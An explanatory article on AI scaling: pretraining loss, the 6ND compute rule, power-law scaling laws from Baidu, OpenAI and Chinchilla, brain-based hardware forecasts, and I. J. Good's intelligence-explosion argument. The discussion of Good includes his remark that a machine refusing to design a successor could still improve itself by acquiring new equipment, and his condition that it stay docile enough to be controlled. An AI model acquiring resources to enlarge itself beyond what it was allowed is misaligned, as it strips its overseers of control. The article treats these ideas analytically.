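# Scaling, Understanding and the Intelligence Explosion: Does More Compute Make AI More Capable, and Is That Self-Improvement?

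## What is scaled up, and what an intelligence explosion would be

An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in machine intelligence, in which machines improve the design of machines and use each improvement to make the next. The classic statement of the idea is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965). Machines have become far more capable since then. The usual explanation is that companies trained successive versions of one broad kind of program, the large language model, with more adjustable numbers, more text and more computing power. Researchers call this scaling, and in this account machines did little of the design work.

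### Networks, parameters and loss

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Text goes in as numbers. The network multiplies those numbers by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, and repeats this over many layers until a final set of numbers comes out. A large model has billions of parameters or more. Engineers choose the architecture, meaning how many layers there are and how they connect, but training sets the values of the parameters.

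A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the first stage of training, pretraining, which uses a very large body of text. The parameters start out random. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts each token from the ones before it, and a formula turns those predictions into a single measure of error. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how each parameter affected the error, and the training program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the real text more likely. The process then repeats with the next stretch of text. Nothing in the procedure is specific to grammar, chemistry or arithmetic. The hope is that the regularities the model learns from one text will help it predict another.

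Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the exact definition of the error with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", "like" 0.5 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.2 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, and their average, about 1.5, is the loss. A token given a probability of 1 would add nothing to the total before averaging, while one given 0.001 would add 6.9, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. If more training raised the probability of "chocolate" to 0.4, the loss on this sentence would fall to about 1.3.

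The same quantity is also called log-perplexity, and it measures compression too. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and a token with a probability of one eighth takes three. A model that predicts a text better can therefore encode it in less space. This is why OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

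Reported losses differ by small amounts. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI put its 2022 model GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and has since gone below 0.8. Undoing the logarithm gives a typical probability for the correct token of roughly 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 45% at a loss of 0.8. These values are meaningful only for the text used in the test, which was code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had held out of training. They also depend on how a model cuts text into tokens. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) relays the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

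Loss is also distinct from capability, which is how well a system can do tasks. Capability tends to rise as loss falls, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a model can also become more capable without any change in its pretraining loss, for reasons explained below.

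### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A common rule of thumb, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. Making a prediction costs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how to adjust the parameters costs about four more. So a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about $6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13}$, or $6 \times 10^{24}$, operations. The rule assumes that every parameter takes part in processing every token, and it covers pretraining only.

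For a given design, the size of the network and the amount of text therefore determine the compute, so engineers don't add compute separately. A developer with a fixed compute budget can choose how to split it between parameters and tokens, but doubling the parameters means halving the tokens.

Pretraining a model with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes about $10^{26}$ operations. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than this, and many far less (reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). He said these included models that had advanced the frontier of capability, and that people tend to overestimate the compute involved.

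### What happens after pretraining

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or finish tasks. In the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Scoring is easiest where a computer can check the result, as with a sum or code that has to pass tests. Kaplan's list of what this stage teaches includes solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. In Raschka's slightly different description, pretraining supplies knowledge and later training gives the model access to it. Neither description establishes how much reinforcement learning adds to a model's abilities and how much it only unlocks.

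Developers scale this stage too. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it tuned reinforcement learning for its model MAI-Thinking-1 so that the model would keep improving over many thousands of steps.

Compute can also go into answering. Many recent models write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they reply, and every token of it takes computation. Only the forward part of the rule of thumb applies here, about two operations per parameter for each token. The 100-billion-parameter model above would therefore use about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations on 10,000 tokens of reasoning, or about a three-billionth of its training compute. A service that gives billions of such answers can use as much compute as training did.

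Pretraining loss captures neither of these. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. thezvi reads OpenAI's figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages. The contributions within those stages are hard to separate. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more compute while answering and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months, around the time that capabilities sped up on most of its measures.

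"Scaling" may refer to a larger network, more text, more reinforcement learning or longer thinking when the model is used. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, combined most of these in a February 2025 post, quoted in *LLM progress*, which said that a model's intelligence grows roughly as the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On that account, every tenfold increase in spending produces the same gain. The claim is imprecise because intelligence has no agreed unit, and the shape of the curve depends on the unit chosen.

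### Power laws

Loss does have a unit, and when researchers plot it against parameters, data or compute they tend to find a power law. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor too. For a loss $L$ that falls with compute $C$ this means

$$L = kC^{-a}$$

with constants $k$ and $a$. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log L = \log k - a \log C$$

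which is the equation of a straight line with slope $-a$. On ordinary axes the same relation is a curve that drops steeply and then flattens. On logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, it is straight, and anyone with a ruler can extend it.

The exponent $a$ determines how quickly loss falls as compute grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reported an early fit with $a$ at 0.057 for compute. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.057}$, or 0.88, a cut of 12%. Halving the loss would take about 190,000 times the compute. The line can look like steady progress on a chart, but each further 12% cut takes ten times as much compute as the last. Whether a 12% cut is small or large depends on what the model can do afterwards that it could not do before.

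### Good's argument

Good had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking and early computers, and he wrote when no machine could hold a conversation. His argument is only a few sentences long. Spelled out, it is as follows.

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it could design something better than itself.
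4. The better machine could do the same again, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

I. J. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the missed date does not refute his argument.

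The argument requires only a machine that surpasses people at designing machines, even if it is bad at poetry, so the definition is broader than necessary. The definition is also too weak, because it compares the machine with any single person. The machine's makers would presumably be a large organisation, and a machine that outdoes every individual engineer might still not outdo several thousand of them working together. Running many copies of the machine would close that gap, but would require enough computers to run them.

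The bigger gap in the argument is between designing better machines and causing an explosion. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and designs a successor that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, then 117.5, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as the argument requires, but the scores never pass 120. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote Good's sentence and object more generally that the explosion may not follow if improvements get harder to find, or if the loop has to wait for something the machines cannot supply. They also define an intelligence explosion more strictly, as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Good meant only that machines would leave people far behind.

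The 1965 paper discusses scaling as well as design. B. V. Bowden had said on television that building a machine with the intelligence of a man would be pointless, since there was an easier and more usual way of making human brains. Good conceded that a human-level machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that whoever could build one could build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". He gave no derivation for this figure. It is a guess about returns to resources, and Good uses it to get from a human-level machine to the ultraintelligent one with which his argument about design begins. He also remarked that a machine that refused to design its own replacement could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

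His view of how much the builders would have to understand was mixed. He began by saying that designing such a machine requires knowing more about the human brain, human thought, or both. Yet he expected the machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, and he thought the network might learn the meanings of words through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, so its designers could do without a detailed theory of meaning. They would find the right settings by successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment. This is a fairly good description of how companies now build language models.

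### Three claims to keep apart

People, not ultraintelligent machines, supplied most of the resources behind the recent rise in capability. They raised the money, bought the chips and gathered the text. This rise may support Good's argument, because it shows that large networks trained on experience do become capable, and they might become capable enough to take over the design work. It may instead point to a different route from the one he described, because if spending alone keeps raising capability, machines may surpass people without ever having designed anything. Or it may have no bearing on his argument, since progress that people pay for and direct doesn't test what would happen if machines directed it.

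More compute is only one reason models improve. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The figure is based on a chart of loss against date. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute instead, and until someone publishes that chart, the public data cannot show how much of the drop came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods. McCandlish's remark about modest training runs suggests that methods matter a good deal.

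Much of the argument about scaling and explosions conflates three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a system of fixed design does better on tasks when it is given more parameters, data or compute. The second is that nobody understands why, which can mean either that no theory explains the straight lines or that no one can tell in advance which abilities a given loss will bring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom thezvi quotes, made the latter complaint about OpenAI's chart, saying that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on it. The third claim is that an intelligence explosion follows.

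Scale could go on raising capability for decades without an explosion, if each gain needed ten times as much compute as the one before and chip factories grew at an ordinary pace. An explosion could also come from machines that found better designs on a fixed stock of chips, even in a world with a complete theory of neural networks. Our ignorance about why scaling works affects how an explosion would unfold, though it isn't evidence that one will happen. Without a theory that predicts which changes will help, even a very clever machine has to test its ideas, and each test takes computing power and time.

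## The idea that more neurons or faster hardware means more intelligence

Decades before anyone plotted loss against compute, a few researchers expected machine intelligence to come from better hardware. They had no large neural networks to measure, so they reasoned from brains. If a brain is a computer of a certain size, then we can estimate its size and predict when a machine will match it.

### A forecast from the retina

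The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, made one of the best-known estimates. He began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain. Each carries a signal about an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, roughly ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

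$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$$

instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or $10^{14}$ instructions a second.

Most of the uncertainty is in that last multiplication. It assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computation per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that someone could write programs for memory or language as efficient as an edge detector. Moravec checked the figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Deep Blue and Kasparov played about equally well, so the two figures are consistent if Kasparov's brain worked at one-thirtieth efficiency when playing chess. Moravec found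 that plausible, but he had no separate measurement of it, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded plausible too.

Other estimates vary widely. The review *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range from $10^{13}$ to $10^{16}$ operations a second. *Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), describes a 1992 workshop where some participants thought single neurons might compute so much that the computers of the day were ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain.

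Moravec expected 100 million MIPS to reach home computers before 2030. He also used hardware to explain the history of AI. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, because funding had shrunk and more groups were sharing it. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles. He gave learning a role too, since the best programs at 1 MIPS were hand-crafted, but programs at 100 MIPS had so many parameters that a learning procedure set them better than a programmer could.

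Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his teacher John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed with him. McCarthy thought existing computers were already sufficient and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. The history fits both views fairly well, since speech recognition improved while computers got faster and researchers switched to statistical methods. In a 1998 exchange with Moravec, the economist Robin Hanson asked whose hardware was supposed to matter. If it was the median researcher's, the field could speed up by firing most of its people and giving supercomputers to the rest, and Hanson wondered whether Moravec would endorse that.

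### Kurzweil, Sutton and Gwern

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) extended the hardware trend backwards and forwards in time. He plotted speed per $1,000 for 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The plot curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, which meant that growth was faster than exponential. Speed per $1,000 had doubled every three years before 1950 and was doubling every year by 2001. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology on the curve, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Kurzweil expected shrinking transistors to reach their limit by 2019 and a sixth technology to take over.

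He then asked what a thousand scientists could do if each were a thousand times more intelligent than today's and worked a thousand times faster. He answered that one year would be like a millennium. This figure accounts only for their speed, not their number or intelligence, presumably because nobody knows how to calculate the effect of being a thousand times more intelligent.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, drew a more careful conclusion from the same decades. He looked back at chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers had first built in what they knew, such as the principles of good chess or the anatomy of the vocal tract. This helped for a while, but as computation got cheaper, simpler methods that used far more of it did better. Sutton named search and learning as two kinds of method that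 keep improving as computation grows. His claim is about which methods win when hardware is growing, so it leaves room for ideas, because someone still had to find the methods that could use the extra computation.

A year later OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. The pseudonymous writer Gwern responded with an essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). According to the strong version of the hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. On this view, a powerful network is a scaled-up weak one, much as a human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain. Gwern attributed a weak version to DeepMind, in which researchers can scale up each part of the mind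 but first have to invent the parts one by one.

Put together, these writers supply an argument that none of them states in quite this form:

1. Brains differ in ability mainly because they differ in how much hardware they have.
2. The same is true of machines.
3. The hardware available to machines keeps growing.

If all three premises hold, machines will eventually overtake people, even if nobody understands intelligence. Sutton's argument doesn't rely on the first premise, and he thought it was a mistake to imitate human thought.

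The third premise has held up well, though Moravec's thirty-year standstill shows that cheap computers don't advance AI unless somebody spends money to use them for it. He misjudged that spending, doubting that anyone would tie up a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to produce one artificial human when millions of natural ones were available. Yet the same paper contains a good reason to do so. Moravec expected factories to train programs on supercomputers and copy the results into many smaller machines. One very expensive training run can pay for itself when the makers can sell any number of copies.

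### Elephants and whales

In its simplest form, the idea that more neurons means more intelligence is false. If the number of neurons determined intelligence, elephants would be far more intelligent than humans. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) estimates that the brain of one adult male African elephant had 257 billion neurons, about three times the usual human figure of 86 billion. The team broke down half the brain into a suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that belonged to neurons, counted samples under a microscope, and doubled the resulting total.

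Of those neurons, 97.5% are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The researchers speculate that the elephant needs them for its trunk. Much of perception, planning and language depends on the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The elephant's cortex weighs twice as much as ours but has only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in a human.

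The group concluded that human ability goes with the number of neurons in the cortex alone. It had earlier proposed that the combined number in the cortex and cerebellum tracked ability best, a measure on which elephants far exceed humans. However, Herculano-Houzel had correctly predicted in 2009 that the elephant's cortex would have far fewer neurons than ours.

Whales are a harder case. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37.2 billion cortical neurons, almost twice as many as a human, and concluded that the number of cortical neurons cannot explain human superiority. They used stereology, a method of counting cells in small, randomly placed volumes of tissue and scaling up. They counted an average of 198 neurons per animal, so each one stood for nearly 190 million. Extrapolating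 from a small sample can be reasonable, as it is in opinion polls, and the ten whales gave fairly consistent results, from 29 to 46 billion. But consistent results don't rule out a fault in the sampling, because it would affect all ten animals alike.

In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025), Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues suspect such a fault. They applied the method used on elephants to half the brain of one minke whale and estimated 3.2 billion cortical neurons, whereas an earlier stereological study of the species had estimated 12.8 billion. Based on the pattern in related land mammals, they also expect the pilot whale to have only about 3 billion.

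| Species | Cortical neurons (billions) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot whale | 37.2 | Stereology, ten animals |
| Pilot whale | about 3 | Prediction from related land mammals |
| Human | about 16 | Count of nuclei |
| Minke whale | 12.8 | Stereology |
| Minke whale | 3.2 | Count of nuclei, one animal |
| Gorilla, orangutan | about 9 | Estimate |
| Chimpanzee | about 8 | Estimate |
| African elephant | 5.6 | Count of nuclei, one animal |
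| Baboon, macaque | 1 to 3 | Count of nuclei |

Herculano-Houzel is an author of the recount, a co-inventor of its method and the main proponent of the hypothesis that the pilot whale would count against, so an independent count would be stronger evidence. Still, counts for the same species differ fourfold, so at least one method is badly wrong, and the pilot whale is a doubtful counterexample for now.

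A single counterexample among animals is enough to refute the claim that total neuron count determines intelligence. Comparing species, however many, cannot establish that cortical neurons are the cause of intelligence, because species also differ in wiring, lifespan, length of childhood and social life, and there is no agreed test for comparing the intelligence of a whale with that of an ape.

The counts do show that a brain's design matters. By the fits that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use, ten times as many neurons goes with a brain about 20 times as heavy in mammals other than primates, but only about 13 or 14 times as heavy in primates. Among other mammals, species with larger brains have their cortical neurons spread more thinly, while primates largely avoid this. So the human brain may well be a scaled-up primate brain, as Gwern put it, but it matters that the brain being scaled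 up is a primate's. That is closer to Sutton's point about methods that scale than to the idea that bigger is better.

### Larger and smaller brains among people

Comparing people with one another removes most of the differences in design. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues, covering more than 8,000 people, found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence-test scores. According to the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a re-analysis found a correlation of 0.39 for healthy adults who took better tests, and a single sample of 18,426 people in the UK Biobank health study gave 0.28. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) pooled data on more than 26,000 people and also found a positive association.

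The link between brain volume and intelligence is real but modest. At a correlation of 0.24, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average would score, on average, about 3.6 points higher on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15. Volume would then account for about 6% of the variation in scores, or 15% at the highest estimate. Men also have considerably larger brains than women on average, with little or no difference in mean intelligence.

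Volume is a poor guide to the number of neurons, too. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the widely cited figure of 86 billion neurons to four brains, all from men, and calculated that the true male average could be from 73 to 99 billion. Five women's brains in another study implied an average of 61 to 73 billion. The second-lightest of those five had the most neurons and the second-heaviest had the fewest, though five brains are too few to rule out a weak relation.

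The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies of the human cortex in which individuals differed by 100% or more in their number of neurons. The lowest count, 7.2 billion, is below the estimate for a chimpanzee. Some of that spread must be counting error. But if much of it is real, two people can differ in cortical neurons by as much as a typical person and a chimpanzee do, and nobody thinks that people differ nearly that much in ability.

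None of this shows that extra brain tissue makes a person score higher. Genes or childhood nutrition could enlarge the brain and raise scores by separate routes. The decisive experiment would enlarge the brains of randomly chosen people and compare their scores with other people's, but nobody can do this. The weak correlation also doesn't refute the idea that size matters between species, because human brains vary over a narrow range of sizes, which tends to hide the effect of size.

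### Speed, memory, copies and quality

The second premise is ambiguous in a way that neuron counts can't settle. More hardware can mean a machine that thinks faster, remembers more, exists in more copies or has better thoughts.

Vinge used a thought experiment to separate speed from intelligence. He asked whether a thousand years of experience would give a dog's mind, running at very high speed, a single human insight, and assumed the reader would say no. He called a human-level mind that merely runs fast "weakly superhuman", and thought that many speculations about superintelligence considered only this kind. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from us more in the way that we differ from a dog, though he admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like.

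The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar division in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes the third kind, a quality superintelligence, as at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent".

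Speed alone would be a large advantage. The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours while a friend drops a teacup. He says the cup would seem to fall for several hours, but a one-metre fall takes about 0.45 seconds, which would seem like about an hour and a quarter. A mind running a million times faster than ours could do about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

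Copies help most with work that divides into parts. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people searching at once would be only a little faster than one. A group's members also know different things, an advantage that identical copies of one program would lack at first. Copies are cheap to make, though, and Moravec pointed out that every customer's copy of a trained program is "born" fully educated.

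A machine also needs enough memory for its speed. Moravec estimated that the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, store about one byte each, or 100 million megabytes in total. That is one megabyte for each MIPS (million instructions per second) of the brain's estimated speed, about the same ratio as in ordinary computers. A machine with far less memory for its speed seems fast but can run only small programs, and doubling its speed would not let it hold more.

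Bostrom argued that each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so in the long run all three could do the same tasks. This argument can only hold above some threshold of intelligence, because a fast dog would not design a better mind, though a fast human-level mind might, as Good's argument requires.

Speed can improve quality, however, if a system has a way to use it. Deep Blue's builders denied that it had any intelligence and attributed much of its success to raw speed, which let it look an average of fourteen half-moves ahead. Kasparov, its opponent, thought he was facing an "alien intelligence". Given the same time, a slower Deep Blue would have played worse moves. The dog has no comparable way to turn extra time into better ideas. Chess programs have search, and writing out reasoning before answering serves a similar purpose for language models.

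### What a larger network learns

The dog is a poor model for a larger neural network. A network with more parameters runs more slowly than a smaller one on the same chips because it does more arithmetic for every token. Its advantage is that during training it can learn things that the smaller network does not learn at all.

Gwern observes that networks tend to learn the easiest thing that works, and memorising is easy. For example, there are 10,000 ways to add two numbers between 0 and 99, and Gwern guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of such answers in the space that a general method of adding would take up. For numbers up to 999 there are a million pairs, and each further digit multiplies the number of pairs by 100, but the method of adding column by column stays the same. With enough varied examples, storing the answers takes more space than storing the method. A network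 with enough capacity, data and training may then switch to the method, which also works on sums that were never in the training text.

The same pressure applies to language. A network first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words go together. Later improvements reduce the loss by less but are harder to learn. Gwern gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. Always choosing the right pronoun, rather than guessing between "he" and "she", would lower a model's average error by less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any reader would notice the difference immediately. Keeping track of whether a character in a story is alive or dead would lower the average error even less.

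GPT-3 was evidence for this view. It could learn a new task from a few examples in its input, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so, and GPT-2 had shown much less of this ability. Gwern had earlier found the general argument unconvincing, because learning the subtle lessons might have required more text than exists, or a network might have kept absorbing facts without learning to reason. Gwern also knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers where the new abilities would appear.

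The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not, and would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning. That was wrong, since language models have become far better at reasoning. But their developers also added reinforcement learning and longer thinking, so the failed prediction does not show that size alone caused the improvement.

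A rough comparison with people suggests how much the way of learning matters. At Moravec's estimate of $10^{14}$ instructions a second, a brain performs about $6 \times 10^{22}$ instructions in its first twenty years. Training a trillion-parameter model takes $10^{26}$ operations, about 1,600 times as many. This comparison treats an instruction and an arithmetic operation as equal and ignores whatever evolution had already built into the brain. At the top estimate of $10^{16}$ instructions a second, the ratio falls to about 16. Even so, the comparison fits Vinge's expectation that the software would take many false starts, so human-level machines would arrive only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain.

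Researchers can also train one network design at many sizes on the same text, change nothing else, and measure the effect of the extra parameters. The equivalent experiment is impossible with brains.

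## Scaling laws: how prediction error falls with size, data and compute

A team at the Chinese technology company Baidu ran experiments of this kind years before chatbots became popular. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) covers translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, the team took samples of a large training set, starting at about a thousandth of the whole and roughly doubling the size each time. They trained networks of many sizes on each sample and kept the one with the lowest error on data not used in training. The project took about 50 years of processor time on GPUs, the chips used to train most networks.

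In all four tasks, the error fell as a power law of the amount of data. Theorists had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but most of the measured exponents were much smaller. Language had the smallest, at 0.06 to 0.09. Ten times the data would cut the error by 68% with an exponent of 0.5, but cuts it by 14% with the 0.066 that the team found for word-prediction models.

The team also tried different designs on the same task. One word model had twice as many layers as another, and a third had a quite different internal structure, but all three improved at almost exactly the same rate as the data grew. A better design lowered the whole line without making it steeper, and the team found nothing that improved the exponent.

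*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish at OpenAI, extended these measurements to parameters and compute. The main experiments used the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The networks ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Loss followed a power law in each of parameters, data and compute, as long as the other two were not limiting performance.

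| Quantity | Exponent | Cut in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 11% | about 1 million times |

The compute exponent of 0.057 given earlier comes from the raw runs. The exponent of 0.050 given here corrects for compute wasted in those runs by processing text in batches of the wrong size, and the team preferred it for forecasting.

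The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. A transformer with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The team had no theory from which to derive its formulas, and compared them to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules.

### Splitting a budget between parameters and data

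OpenAI's results also implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the network about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that this seems to contradict the exponents, since loss falls faster with data than with parameters. OpenAI reasoned that larger networks learn more from each token, so the best use of compute is to train a very large network and stop early. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, were each trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

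Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer. This DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. It estimated the best split in three ways:

1. It trained networks of each size for four different lengths of time and found which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
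2. It fixed nine compute budgets and varied the network's size within each. On a chart of loss against size, each budget gave a valley, with the best size at the bottom.
3. It fitted a formula to all the final losses.

All three methods implied that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the compute, the network should be about three times larger and trained on about three times as much text.

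Much of the disagreement came from the learning rate, a training setting that determines how far each step moves the parameters. Engineers lower it during a run, because large steps make fast progress early on and small ones settle the parameters at the end. OpenAI used the same schedule for all its models and took some of its losses from partway through a run, when the steps were still large and the loss was higher than in a run planned to end there. This made short runs look worse than they were and distorted the estimate of how fast the network should grow with the budget. OpenAI's networks were also mostly much smaller than DeepMind's, and the trend bends slightly as models grow.

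DeepMind tested its rule against OpenAI's at a budget of $10^{21}$ operations. OpenAI's rule gave an optimal size of about 4.7 billion parameters, and DeepMind's gave about 2.9 billion. The team trained a network close to each size, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss. It then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions from many subjects, it scored 67.5%, over seven percentage points higher than Gopher.

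### The formula and its floor

The formula from the third method is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is again the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The first term, $E$, is the loss that a perfect predictor would have. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. After "my favourite colour is", several words are possible, and no amount of intelligence reveals which one a stranger chose. The second term is the extra loss of a network with only $N$ parameters, even after unlimited training. The third is the extra loss from stopping after $D$ tokens.

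The published values are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For Chinchilla the formula gives

$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

The same calculation works for other models, including ones that nobody has trained.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
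|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| A hundred times both | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Gopher's shortage of data raised its prediction error far more than its size lowered it. Even an infinitely large network trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would only reduce the error to 1.85.

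Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the loss by about 0.12. The next hundredfold increase lowers it by about 0.06. The first increase raises the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token from about 14% to 16%, and a perfect predictor would reach 18%.

These exponents are much larger than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's formula assumes error can fall to zero. Fitting that formula to a curve that flattens out near 1.7 gives a smaller exponent.

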